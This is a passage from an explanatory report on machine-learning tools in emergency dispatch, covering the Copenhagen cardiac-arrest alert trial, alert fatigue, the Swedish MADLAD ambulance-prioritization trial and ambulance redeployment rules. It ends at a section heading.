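Developers can reduce these problems by using outcomes recorded outside the control room, such as a hospital diagnosis or the vital signs a crew measures on arrival. In Norway, nurses on a response unit staffed by family doctors triaged patients again in person. According to *Utilisation of a GP-staffed emergency response unit*, the nurses moved about 19% of the patients in the dispatch center's second-highest priority group into the two most urgent categories on their own scale. Such comparisons can reveal under-triage that doesn't appear in the call record.

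But outside outcomes are often missing for the calls where workarounds do the most damage. If staff cancel a call, no crew measures the patient's pulse, and the training data for a model built only on patients who reached hospital omits that case. A service would have to ring back a random sample of cancelled and low-priority callers to learn what happened to them. If it has kept recordings, it could also compare a sample of them with the entries, as Penman did. In one of his samples, the police could not provide recordings for 42 of the first 120 calls he chose, mainly because people had rung local stations, which didn't record calls.

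## Cardiac arrest alerts, false alarms and alert fatigue

In 2018 Copenhagen's ambulance service began testing a model that detects cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood, from the audio of live calls rather than from typed answers. The model detected more arrests than the staff did, and sooner. But in a randomized trial, showing staff its alerts made no clear difference to how many arrests they recognized.

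A patient in cardiac arrest needs chest compressions (cardiopulmonary resuscitation, or CPR) immediately, and often only the caller is there to give them. The chance of survival falls by about 10% with each minute without CPR and an electric shock, according to the Swedish doctoral thesis *Race against time* (Byrsell, 2024). Staff can coach the caller through compressions, but first they have to realize that the heart has stopped. Some patients keep gasping for a while, and the caller may describe this as breathing. *Kunstig intelligens, stemmegenkelse og perspektiver i sundhedsvæsenet* (2017), a presentation by Den Præhospitale Virksomhed, which ran the region's ambulance services, estimated that about 250 of the region's 1,300 arrests a year went unrecognized until the ambulance arrived.

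### From speech to an alert

The Danish company Corti built the model. One part turns the audio of the call into text, and another estimates from the text how likely a cardiac arrest is. It repeats the estimate every second, using everything said so far. If the probability passes a fixed threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. (Copenhagen's dispatchers, who are nurses and paramedics, also take the calls.)

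In an example from the 2017 presentation, the dispatcher asks 22 seconds into a call whether the patient is breathing, and the relative isn't sure. At 1:13 the relative says that the breathing has changed and sounds like snoring. Two seconds later the alert appears, with a probability above 90% and a suggestion to start compressions. The example was meant to show how the model can detect cardiac arrest despite misleading signals, but it also shows a weakness of such alerts, because a trained dispatcher has just heard the same words and may have reached the same conclusion.

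For *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (2019), Blomberg, Folke and colleagues trained a model on recordings of Copenhagen's emergency calls from 2014, labeled by whether the patient was in cardiac arrest. They did not write rules about signs such as snoring. They took the labels mainly from a national registry of arrests, not from control room records, and tested the model on recordings it had not been trained on.

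Of 108,607 calls, 918 were about a cardiac arrest that the model or the dispatcher could have detected. The model detected 84.1% of these and the dispatchers 72.4%. The model was also faster, with a median of 44 seconds compared with 54 for the dispatchers. But it had more false alarms, with a specificity of 97.3% compared with 98.8% for the dispatchers. The researchers had to estimate the dispatchers' false alarms by searching the call logs for words such as "arrest" and "lifeless".

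The model and the dispatchers tended to miss the same patients. The model alone found 117 of the arrests, the dispatchers alone found 10, and both missed 136. If the dispatchers had accepted every correct alert and still found those 10, they would have found 85% of the arrests.

### The randomized trial

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether dispatchers would do that. The model ran on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. When it flagged a possible arrest, a computer randomized whether the dispatcher saw the alert. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but those who accepted one were supposed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

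The researchers randomized 5,242 flagged calls, showing the alert in 2,581 and hiding it in 2,661. Most of the flags were false. They also excluded some true arrests for reasons set beforehand, such as when someone had started CPR before calling or when the call was a repeat. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognized the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
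| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

The difference in recognition was 2.6 percentage points and could easily have been chance (p = 0.15). The alerts did not speed up recognition either, although there was time to save. On average, dispatchers recognized the arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after a hidden alert would have appeared.

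The model worked about as well as it had on the recordings from 2014, with a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 97.4%. This is reassuring, because models often do worse on live data several years newer than their training data. But its server was too small, so it processed only 169,049 of the 226,130 calls the service received, or about 75%. If the missing calls were like the ones it processed, the system as installed flagged only about 64% of all arrests. Dispatchers recognized 77.5% of the arrests in the calls the model processed.

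### What the trial could have detected

Randomizing only flagged calls was efficient, since an alert can't help in a call that never triggers one. It also meant the trial tested dispatchers on fairly easy cases. Those who saw no alert recognized 90.5% of the flagged arrests, well above their 77.5% rate for arrests in general.

This left little room for improvement. The researchers had planned for about 356 arrests in each group, enough to detect a gain of 10 points, because the model had beaten the dispatchers by about that much across all arrests in the old recordings. But in the trial, even perfect use of the alerts could have raised recognition by only 9.5 points, from 90.5% to 100%.

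A trial of this size would almost certainly have detected such a perfect response, but it was much less likely to detect a more realistic one. If the alerts had halved the share of missed arrests, from 9.5% to about 4.8%, the trial would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of producing a statistically significant result. The researchers would have needed about 750 arrests in each group to reach the 95% chance they wanted.

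A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.6 points worse to 6.8 points better, so the result is compatible with anything from slight harm to a useful benefit. If the true difference were 2.6 points, the alerts would lead dispatchers to recognize one more arrest for every 38 that the model flags. The timing is stronger evidence that dispatchers did not use the alerts much, because it differed by only two seconds when they could have saved 20.

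The alerts may also have improved recognition in the control group. Dispatchers saw alerts in about half of the flagged calls, and Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge that they could have learned from these and improved in the other half. The trial's registration, *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls*, by Emergency Medical Services, Capital Region, Denmark, similarly lists as a question to investigate whether any gain would come from the alerts or from the extra attention staff paid to cardiac arrest once the model was installed. In 2014, dispatchers recognized 655 of the 772 arrests that the model could detect, or 85%. By the time of the trial, they recognized 90.5% without an alert. That improvement is larger than the difference between the groups, though four years of other changes could also explain it.

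Dispatchers who get used to alerts may take the absence of one as a sign that the patient's heart is beating. The trial could not show whether dispatchers did worse on arrests that the model missed, because it left those arrests out. Dispatchers in the trial also had little reason to rely on the absence of an alert, since the computer hid half of the alerts and the server was often down. They would have more reason to rely on it if a more reliable system were in routine use.

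### Why most alerts are false

Of the 169,049 calls the model processed, only 1,110 were about an arrest, or 1 in 152. It found 85.0% of these, about 940. It also flagged 2.6% of the 167,939 other calls, which is about 4,370 false alerts. The positive predictive value was therefore

940 / (940 + 4,370) ≈ 18%

An alert raises the chance of a cardiac arrest from 1 in 152 to about 1 in 6, so it is very informative even though about five of every six alerts are false.

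If the model detected all 1,110 arrests and raised as many false alerts as before, its positive predictive value would rise to only 20%. Raising specificity to 99% at the same sensitivity would double the current value to 36%. Blomberg and colleagues therefore recommended working on specificity.

The service can also change the alert threshold without improving the model. Byrsell, Claesson and Ringh (2021), in *Machine learning can support dispatchers*, tested a model on Swedish calls at several false-positive settings, which change how readily it flags a call as a possible arrest. The next table shows the trade-off between missed arrests and false alarms for Copenhagen's 169,049 calls. Only the middle row uses the measured sensitivity and specificity. The other rows are illustrative and assume that the model's scores for arrests and for other calls follow two bell curves of equal width.

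| Specificity | Sensitivity | Arrests flagged | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 1,060 | 16,790 | 6% |
| 95% | 91% | 1,010 | 8,400 | 11% |
| **97.4%** | **85%** | **940** | **4,370** | **18%** |
| 99% | 74% | 825 | 1,680 | 33% |
| 99.6% | 63% | 700 | 670 | 51% |

The dispatchers' specificity in the trial period was 99.6%, the same as in the last row, and they recognized 77.5% of the arrests. If the assumption about the curves is roughly right, the model would have found only 63% at that specificity. The model may have been more sensitive than the dispatchers mainly because its threshold for flagging an arrest was lower, rather than because it was better at telling arrests from other calls. On the 2014 recordings, the same calculation puts the model and the dispatchers about level. The comparison is crude, partly because the dispatchers saw some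 of the alerts, and it ignores the model's speed.

Most false alerts would not have sent extra ambulances, even if dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups. For 2,764 of the 4,283 false alerts, the dispatcher had already sent the full cardiac arrest response. The researchers estimated that obeying the other 1,519 would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, or about three a day. Dispatchers would have recognized 54 more arrests, one for every 28 extra ambulances. Physician-staffed vehicles, which are part of the full response, would also have made extra trips.

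### Were the dispatchers tired of alerts?

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that the dispatchers had not complied with the alerts. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that no study has investigated why. The obvious explanation is alert fatigue: staff who receive many alerts, or many false ones, may stop paying attention to them.

Copenhagen's dispatchers saw only 2,581 alerts in 16 months, or about five a day for the whole center. If ten dispatchers worked each of three daily shifts, each would have seen an alert about once every six shifts. The alerts were far less frequent than the exception messages that filled the screens in London in 1992.

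A high share of false alerts could still be a problem even if the total number of alerts is low. In the same example, a dispatcher who worked 200 shifts during the trial would have seen about 35 alerts. Six would have been for real arrests, and the dispatcher would probably have recognized five or all six without help. Many dispatchers may never have received an alert during the trial for an arrest they would otherwise have missed.

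The alerts were least reliable when they disagreed with the dispatcher. Across both groups, dispatchers did not recognize 54 of the analyzed arrests, and 1,519 false alerts concerned patients who had not received the full response. Based on these counts, an alert that contradicted the dispatcher was right about 3% of the time, compared with 18% for all alerts. This is approximate, because recognizing an arrest isn't quite the same as sending the full response, and the researchers left some arrests out. A dispatcher who ignored such alerts would usually have been right, but a 3% chance of cardiac arrest may still justify asking the caller another question.

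Fatigue also takes time to develop, so if it explains the result, the alerts should have helped more in the first months of the trial than in the last. The published results do not divide the trial into periods, and 54 missed arrests are probably too few for such a comparison to be informative.

Dispatchers may instead have paid attention to the alerts and responded by asking whether the patient was awake and breathing normally. Most would have been about to ask these questions anyway, so the alerts would have saved no time. The reaction times of 20 and 22 seconds fit well with both this explanation and the possibility that dispatchers simply ignored the alerts. To tell the two apart, researchers could listen to the recordings and compare the first question dispatchers asked after visible alerts with the first they asked after hidden ones.

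Poor timing is less convincing as a general explanation, because the alert came on average about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognized the cardiac arrest, though timing may have mattered in particular calls. The alert was conspicuous but did not interrupt dispatchers' work, so they could finish what they were doing.

### Evidence from hospital alarms

Hospitals have used computer alerts for much longer, and researchers there have studied fatigue directly. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) followed primary care clinicians in New York who received automated reminders about patients' care. For each additional reminder during a visit, the clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. But there was no sign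 that their response to a newly introduced alert declined over time. These findings suggest that fatigue comes from numerous or repetitive alerts, which Copenhagen's dispatchers did not receive.

Sepsis alarms are a closer comparison. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and like cardiac arrest it is much less common than the conditions it resembles. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested a model sold by Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the threshold they tested, the model flagged 18% of the stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis, and only 12% of the flagged patients had it. Checking every alert would have taken staff a lot of work and found only a third of the cases. The study is evidence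 that the alarm performed poorly, but it doesn't show whether the alarm caused fatigue because it didn't measure how staff reacted.

Another sepsis system, TREWS, was better received at five American hospitals. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) found that clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those. In a companion study of 6,877 patients with sepsis, adjusted in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours. That study wasn't randomized, and clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner on better-staffed wards, or for patients whose sepsis was more obvious and easier to treat.

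A randomized trial in Saudi Arabia avoided that problem. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024) compared visible alerts with hidden ones, as the Copenhagen trial had, but switched whole wards from hidden to visible in a random order. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower, after adjustment, when staff could see the alerts. The alerts also led staff to order more blood tests and fluids.

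The Saudi alarm used a fixed rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, rather than a learning system, and it went off for about one patient in seven. Evidently, a simple alarm can help even if it goes off often. One likely reason is that ward staff had hours to examine the patient and could get new information from a blood test, whereas a dispatcher has seconds and can only ask the caller more questions. The Saudi trial also included about 90 times as many patients in its analysis as the Copenhagen trial, so it could detect much smaller effects.

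### Making the alerts more useful

*A higher threshold* would make alerts more credible by removing many false ones, but it would also remove some that could help. In the illustrative table, raising specificity from 97.4% to 99% removes more than 60% of false alerts and about 120 true ones. The remaining true alerts would be for the clearest arrests, which dispatchers are most likely to recognize anyway. They would also come later, because the model would need more of the call before the probability passed the new threshold.

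*Tiered alerts* would require a smaller response when the model gives a lower probability of cardiac arrest. In Copenhagen, accepting an alert meant sending the full response, whether the probability had barely passed the threshold or was close to 100%. A service could keep that instruction for the stronger alerts and use the weaker ones only to suggest a question, such as whether the patient's chest is rising. With the numbers in the table, the weaker tier would contain about 120 arrests and 2,690 false alerts, so about 1 in 24 would be true. Checking each one for ten seconds would take less than eight hours of staff time over 16 months. The larger risk is that staff would learn to ignore the weak alerts and then the strong ones too.

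The question also has to give the dispatcher new information. In the 2014 recordings, dispatchers had already asked about consciousness in 87% of the arrests that only the model recognized, and about breathing in 93%, so a reminder to ask would have helped with few of these calls. In a quarter of them, the caller would have had to leave the phone to reach the patient, and sending the caller to look might help more than repeating the question.

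Explanations might help dispatchers judge which alerts to trust. Copenhagen's model gave none. Hildt thinks this could have made dispatchers hesitant, but finds little evidence on what explanations do in practice. An alert could highlight the words that raised the probability most. If the software had transcribed the caller wrongly, the dispatcher could then dismiss the alert at once. This might be especially useful with callers who have strong accents or don't speak Danish, since Hildt notes that the model had trouble with them. If the transcription was correct, the highlighted words would often be ones the dispatcher already knew. Explanations generated by a second model can also misstate why the first raised the alert.

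*Training* has somewhat better evidence, though not for this model. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that they should have taught the dispatchers more about the model. Byrsell compared Swedish arrest calls before and after dispatchers received training together with a new support system for questioning callers. Among arrests that reviewers considered recognizable, the share that dispatchers recognized rose from 85% to 92%. The share of calls in which they got someone to start compressions rose from 61% to 75%, and the median time to the first compression fell from 240 to 200 seconds.

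These gains are larger than any difference in the Copenhagen trial, but they come from a comparison over time, so other changes may have contributed. Across all arrests, including those that reviewers thought nobody could have recognized, the rise from 79% to 82% could have been due to chance. The median time to send an ambulance lengthened from 88 to 110 seconds.

The Swedish results suggest that more patients could be saved by starting compressions sooner than by recognizing arrests sooner. Byrsell estimated that 25 more patients could have survived if dispatchers had recognized the arrests within 60 seconds, and 73 more if compressions had begun within 90 seconds. Even a perfect alert would help meet the 90-second target only if the caller then started compressions sooner. In Copenhagen, dispatchers who had recognized an arrest started CPR instructions only about 70% of the time. Sometimes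 instructions would have been impossible or unnecessary, but far more patients were lost at this step than at recognition.

Developers have begun to work on that step. According to UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*, a program called ChatCPR did better than human dispatchers in every comparison based on recordings of real calls. It scored 99 to 100% on checklists of what a good instructor should say. The researchers did not test it on live calls, where a caller may be crying, unable to move the patient, or unwilling to start CPR. The Copenhagen trial is a reason for caution, because a model that had beaten dispatchers on recordings made little difference once dispatchers worked with it.

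### Use after the trial

Copenhagen kept the model despite the trial's result. Region Hovedstaden's *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn* (2021), a catalog of the regional government's AI projects, reported that the model was in use as permanent decision support, under a headline saying that AI saves more lives. The ambulance service's director, Freddy Lippert, said that staff recognized 75% of arrests at best and that the model made it possible to recognize 10% more. That matches the gap between the model and dispatchers on recordings. The trial, which Lippert co-authored, found no clear gain when dispatchers worked with the model, and it did not compare survival.

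There was still a reasonable case for keeping the model, since it may have helped a little, did no obvious harm, and was already in place. With the model permanently installed, the service could also have kept hiding a random share of the alerts until it had enough arrests to detect a smaller benefit. With roughly 1,100 eligible arrests a year, the model fully working, and about two-thirds of the flagged arrests meeting the trial's criteria, reaching 1,500 arrests would have taken about two and a half years. It is unclear whether the service did this or still uses the model.

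Other services have made less progress. *Detecting out-of-hospital cardiac arrest using artificial intelligence*, a report by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), describes pilots with Corti on French and Italian calls. They produced preliminary models that needed more and better recordings. In the Swedish test on 851 arrest calls, the model's main advantage was speed. It recognized 86% of the arrests and the dispatchers 84%, but when both recognized the arrest, the model was 28 seconds faster on average. Seattle's fire department also first tried Corti's software on cardiac arrest, but Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reports that the department uses its live prompts only to send less urgent callers to a nurse line.

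Recent reviews show no second randomized trial of cardiac arrest alerts. Silva, Pretto and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, reviewed 59 studies published up to June 2025. Only three concerned recognizing an arrest or organizing the response, and two of those were the Copenhagen studies. Lapostolle, Agostinucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cardiac Arrest*, also base their view of such alerts on the Copenhagen trial, and they compare it with the history of chest compression machines. Those machines improved blood flow in animals and in early studies of patients, but two large randomized trials found no improvement in survival.

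## Models that choose who gets the next ambulance

A learning system in two Swedish regions, Uppsala and Västmanland, has had a clearer effect on dispatchers than the Copenhagen alerts did. When an ambulance becomes free and several lower-priority patients are waiting, the system helps the dispatcher choose who gets it. Spangler and colleagues tested it in a randomized trial called MADLAD. Dispatchers who saw the model's choice usually followed it, and they picked the sickest patient somewhat more often.

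### Several patients and one ambulance

The two regions have about half a million residents and 32 ambulances at peak times. In each control room, two or three nurses take the calls and one dispatcher assigns the vehicles. The nurses' program gives each patient who needs an ambulance one of four priorities, 1A, 1B, 2A or 2B. Ambulances use lights and sirens only for 1A and 1B. Dispatchers usually keep an ambulance free for the next priority 1 patient, so most patients who have to queue are priority 2.

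Some patients assigned priority 2A or 2B are very ill. Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues studied 38,203 patients whom ambulances took to emergency departments in the Uppsala region (*A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, 2019). Between 4% and 5% of those in 2A and 2B went into intensive care or died in hospital, compared with about 7% in 1B and 16% in 1A. More than half of the patients were in 2A or 2B, so priority alone does little to help a dispatcher choose among the people in the queue.

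The trial ran from February 2021 to December 2024, with Västmanland joining for the last six months. A dispatcher with an ambulance to assign selected the waiting patients to compare and pressed a button marked "predict". Under the trial's rules, dispatchers excluded cases where something other than medical risk would settle the choice, such as when one patient was much closer to the ambulance, was lying outdoors in the cold, or already had a nurse at their side.

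The computer then randomly assigned the comparison to one of two groups. In one group, the screen marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model's confidence was fairly high and in orange if it was lower. The dispatcher could click on the mark for more detail. In the other group, the computer stored the scores without showing them. In both groups, the dispatcher made the decision after talking to the nurses who had taken the calls.

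### How the model scores a patient

The model uses *gradient boosting*, which builds a long series of small decision trees. Each tree sorts patients by a few simple questions, such as whether the notes contain a certain word, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. The method works well even when most fields in a record are empty, which is the case here because nurses ask each caller only a fraction of the possible questions. It can also learn that the meaning of one input depends on another. For example, the word "tired" might matter more for a patient of 85 than for one of 25.

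Of the 2,367 inputs, 1,432 are words or two-word phrases that appeared more than 500 times in the notes, and 861 are particular answers to scripted questions. The remaining 74 cover the type of call, its time and location, and the patient's age and sex. From these the model estimates the chance of four outcomes, which count toward the risk score in the ratio 4:2:1:1:

- The crew's first check of airway, breathing, circulation and consciousness finds something abnormal (weight 4).
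- The crew drives the patient to hospital with lights and sirens (weight 2).
- The crew gives treatment, such as drugs or oxygen, or warns the hospital in advance (weight 1).
- The hospital admits the patient within 72 hours, or the patient dies within 30 days (weight 1).

The weights can change who comes first. Suppose the score is a plain weighted average and the model gives two invented patients these chances:

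| | Abnormal first check | Lights and sirens | Treatment | Admission or death | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 20% | 10% | 70% | 50% | 27.5% |
| Patient B | 30% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 28.8% |

Patient B narrowly gets the ambulance. If all four outcomes counted equally, patient A would be well ahead, 37.5% to 31.3%. Data on past calls can't show which weights are right, because that depends on what the service thinks an early ambulance is for. Spangler and colleagues chose their weights so that the score would behave like the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which crews calculate from vital signs.

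### What the trial found

The main question was whether the first available ambulance went to the patient who turned out to have the highest NEWS. Ties counted as correct. After exclusions, the analysis covered 1,245 situations and 2,764 patients.

| | Score shown | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | 660 | 585 |
| Sickest patient by NEWS got the ambulance | 68.3% | 62.5% |
| Average NEWS gap between the chosen patient and the others | 1.08 | 0.62 |
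| Median time from comparison to dispatch | 96 seconds | 202 seconds |
| Median time to dispatch for the chosen patient | 29 minutes | 32 minutes |

The odds of a correct choice were 1.28 times as high with the score (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time. Experienced staff beat chance by only 6.8 percentage points without the score and by 12.6 with it. That is a large relative improvement on a hard task, but it amounts to one more correct choice in every 17 comparisons, and nearly a third of the ambulances still did not go to the sickest patient.

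Spangler and colleagues also ranked patients by the outcomes the model was trained to predict. At the Uppsala site, the patient with the worst combined outcome got the ambulance in 69.6% of situations with the score and 63.0% without it, a similar gain.

When dispatchers could see the model's score, they sent the ambulance to the patient it ranked highest in 80.9% of situations. When they couldn't, they chose the same patient 54.0% of the time, so the score clearly changed their decisions. The contrast with Copenhagen may be due to how each tool fitted into dispatchers' work. Swedish dispatchers requested the score when choosing between patients, and following it took no extra ambulance. In Copenhagen, alerts appeared without a request, and following one meant sending a full emergency response, which the dispatcher had often already done.

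The colors had almost no effect on dispatchers' choices. They followed 81.7% of the red recommendations and 80.3% of the orange ones, although the red ones were more often right. Spangler and colleagues estimated that the gain would have been larger if dispatchers had followed every recommendation.

Dispatchers with the score also made faster decisions, a benefit the researchers had not planned to measure, probably because they spent less time discussing patients with the nurses. But the median time to dispatch across all patients, including those who waited for a later ambulance, was 45 minutes in both groups. The tool changed the order of the queue and shortened the pause before each dispatch, while the number of ambulances stayed the same.

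### How firm the result is

The researchers had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped early because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. Stopping for that reason is less worrying than stopping because the results looked good, but it left the trial with too few cases for a clear answer. The confidence interval starts at 1.00, which would mean no effect. Some vital signs were missing, and the researchers filled the gaps with repeated random estimates. They warn that changing only the random generator's starting number can move the result from significant to non-significant.

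Some dispatchers also seem to have repeated a comparison when the computer hid the score. The researchers had expected this, so their software put repeated comparisons of the same patients in the same group. A dispatcher could still get a new random assignment by adding another patient. Before exclusions, the computer had placed 969 comparisons in the group with scores and 876 in the group without. If each group were equally likely, a gap that large would occur only about 3% of the time. The researchers excluded 350 comparisons because no ambulance had left before the dispatcher compared the same patients again, and 200 of these had begun in the group without scores.

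It is hard to say which way this would bias the result. If dispatchers tried again mainly when the choice was difficult, the group with scores would contain more hard cases and the tool would look worse than it is. Patients in the two groups were similar in age, sex and average NEWS, which is somewhat reassuring. The repeats also suggest that dispatchers found the score useful enough to seek out.

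NEWS is a sensible measure because it is based on vital signs, not on staff decisions about treatment or transport. But it isn't entirely neutral, because the researchers had weighted the model's four outcomes to resemble it. The dispatchers had not been prepared to match NEWS and may have been using another standard, such as pain or how long an elderly patient had been lying on the floor. The trial measured whether the ambulance went to the sicker patient. It did not show that anyone recovered better, and a high NEWS doesn't always mean that arriving sooner will help.

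The trial included only priority 2 adults whose calls nurses had taken, so the result applies to a narrow group. Spangler and colleagues think the tool might help more where call-takers have less medical training, but it might help less if those call-takers' notes contain fewer useful words. Dispatchers also chose which situations to enter into the trial. They compared 4,207 patients, while 12,650 eligible patients waited more than half an hour for dispatch, so the trial missed at least two-thirds of the long waits.

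### Where a free ambulance should wait

MADLAD left out situations in which distance would determine who gets the ambulance. Other models deal mainly with distance and address questions such as where an ambulance should wait when nobody needs it yet.

The usual approach is to send it back to its home station. A better one is to ask where it would add the most cover. Suppose a district produces a share *d* of all emergency calls, and *k* ambulances are stationed close enough to reach it within the time limit. If each is busy a fraction *q* of the time, independently of the others, all of them are busy with probability *q*^*k*. The *expected coverage* of the district, meaning the share of all calls that come from it and find an ambulance free nearby, is

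*d*(1 − *q*^*k*)

The *k*-th ambulance adds the difference between the coverage with *k* ambulances and with *k* − 1, which is

*d*(1 − *q*)*q*^(*k* − 1)

With *q* = 0.3, the first ambulance covers 70% of the district's calls, the second adds 21%, and the third adds 6.3%. The table uses three invented districts, each with its own station, to show where a newly free ambulance should go.

| District | Share of calls | Ambulances already there | Coverage added if *q* = 0.3 | Coverage added if *q* = 0.6 |
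|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60% | 2 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| Suburb | 30% | 1 | 6.3% | 7.2% |
| Village | 10% | 0 | 7.0% | 4.0% |

On a normal day, the next ambulance should go to the village, which has no cover, rather than to the city, which already has two. On a day when ambulances are busy 60% of the time, it should go to the city instead, because two are often not enough there and a third will answer more calls than a first one in the village. This rule covers the most calls, but it leaves the village without an ambulance on the days when help from elsewhere is slowest. A service that finds this unacceptable has to add a minimum level of cover for each district.

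Data from Central Norway show why small places are vulnerable. *Using machine learning to assess the extent of busy ambulances* (Næss, Krüger and colleagues, 2024) estimated which ambulances would normally have responded to each of 216,787 acute incidents. Ambulances were busy 17.6% of the time where there was only one likely responder, and 32.6% of the time where there were more than two. If we apply the formula to a place with three ambulances, at least one will be free about 97% of the time, compared with 82% in the place with one, so the busier area has better cover. Each 10-percentage-point rise in the chance that an ambulance was busy was associated with a delay of 1.2 minutes in places with a single likely responder, compared with 0.4 minutes where there were more than two.

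The formula assumes that ambulances are busy independently of one another. This assumption is least accurate when free ambulances are scarce and accuracy matters most, because a crowded hospital can delay several crews at once and an icy morning can keep a whole district's fleet busy. The formula also counts an ambulance that is one second inside the time limit as full cover and one that is a second outside it as no cover.

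*An Efficient Heuristic for Real-Time Ambulance Redeployment* (Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei, 2015) proposes sending each ambulance, as soon as it becomes free, to the station where it adds the most expected coverage. In a simulation of the Utrecht region with 19 ambulances, this cut late arrivals from 9.5% to 7.9% compared with fixed home stations. A simpler rule, which sent each ambulance wherever it would reach the most people who had no cover, hardly helped because it prepared the region only for the next call.

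### A test in a working control room

The ambulance service in Flevoland, another Dutch region, tried the coverage rule and a related one for 12 weeks in late 2015. An arrow on the dispatcher's map suggested which ambulance to move and where. *Ambulance Dispatch Center Pilots Proactive Relocation Policies to Enhance Effectiveness* (van Buuren, Jagtenberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that the share of high-urgency patients reached within 15 minutes rose from 94.4% earlier that year to between 96.0% and 97.3% in the four stages of the pilot. Across some 2,565 calls, that is about 60 fewer late arrivals than the earlier rate would have produced.

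The difference is too large to be luck, but the pilot had no control group. It ran from September to December, and the comparison period ran from January to August. The service's on-time rate had already been rising, from 92% in 2010 to 94% in 2014, and crews were on strike during the last three stages. But high-urgency calls rose during the pilot while the number of ambulances did not, which should have lowered the on-time rate. The rule probably helped, but these figures are not enough to determine by how much.

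The researchers had to change both rules before dispatchers could use them. Night crews in rural stations were allowed to sleep, so the software could not move them or send another ambulance to wait where they slept. Each crew kept a default home station unless a move was worthwhile, whereas London's 1992 software had ignored home stations. In the first three weeks, dispatchers followed every suggestion and made 480 moves, compared with about 420 in a normal three-week period. Crews complained, and the researchers then dropped suggestions with little benefit. Moves fell to between 328 and 360 per stage, and response times were still better than before the pilot.

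Van Buuren and colleagues report that some dispatchers initially disliked the idea of software telling them how to work. They warmed to it once they found they kept the final say, and the service adopted the tool permanently. Dispatchers still had to fill gaps in the software. For example, it could suggest sending a crew across the region shortly before the end of its shift, and the dispatcher would pick another crew with more hours left.

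People wrote both of Flevoland's rules, which relied mainly on population figures and driving times. Neither rule was a learning system, but the pilot is still useful evidence about learned models, because sleeping crews and shift changes would also affect moves suggested by a learned model.

### Why the nearest ambulance can be the wrong one

Dispatchers also have to decide which ambulance to send to a patient. The most common rule is to send the closest free one, but according to *Multi-criteria assignment problems for optimising the emergency medical services (EMS)*, the proof that this isn't always the best choice dates back to 1972.

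Suppose a town and a village have one ambulance each, and a call comes from a farm between them. The town's ambulance is 6 minutes away and the village's is 8. Each ambulance takes 4 minutes to reach a patient in its own area and 16 minutes to reach one in the other area. Nine in ten of the next calls will come from the town.

The town's ambulance would reach the patient at the farm 2 minutes sooner than the village's. But a second patient who calls before the dispatched ambulance is free will wait an average of 14.8 minutes if the dispatcher sent the town's ambulance and 5.2 minutes if the dispatcher sent the village's, a difference of 9.6 minutes. Sending the village's ambulance gives a lower average wait if the chance of a second call in that time is above about 21%.

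Minimizing average response time ignores how much more a minute matters to some patients than to others. Reaching a patient in cardiac arrest two minutes sooner is worth far more than possibly saving ten minutes for a later patient with a broken wrist. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento, 2026) reviews several rules that send the nearest ambulance to the most urgent patients and consider future cover only for the rest. Optimization can produce much the same policy without being given such a rule. In the simulation in *Two-Tiered Ambulance Dispatch and Redeployment considering Patient Severity Classification Errors*, the optimized policy passed over the nearest ambulance for fewer than one in ten high-risk patients, and gave much less weight to distance for low-risk ones. The benefit of such policies depends on triage, because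 a seriously ill patient whom a call-taker gives a low priority may now get a more distant ambulance as well as a later place in the queue.

The choice of target matters as much as the method. *Dynamic ambulance dispatching* (Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei, 2016) reports that a rule built on expected coverage reduced late arrivals by 18% in a simulation but lengthened the average response time by 37%. The longer average is probably due to how the rule treats patients whom no ambulance can reach in time. For them, it picks the ambulance whose absence will hurt future coverage least, however far away it is, because an arrival that is 20 minutes late counts the same as one that is a minute late. Jagtenberg and colleagues did not claim that the rule was better in practice than sending the nearest ambulance. A learning system rewarded only for meeting a time limit could learn the same behavior,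 which would be harder to spot than in a written formula.

### Learned assignment in simulation

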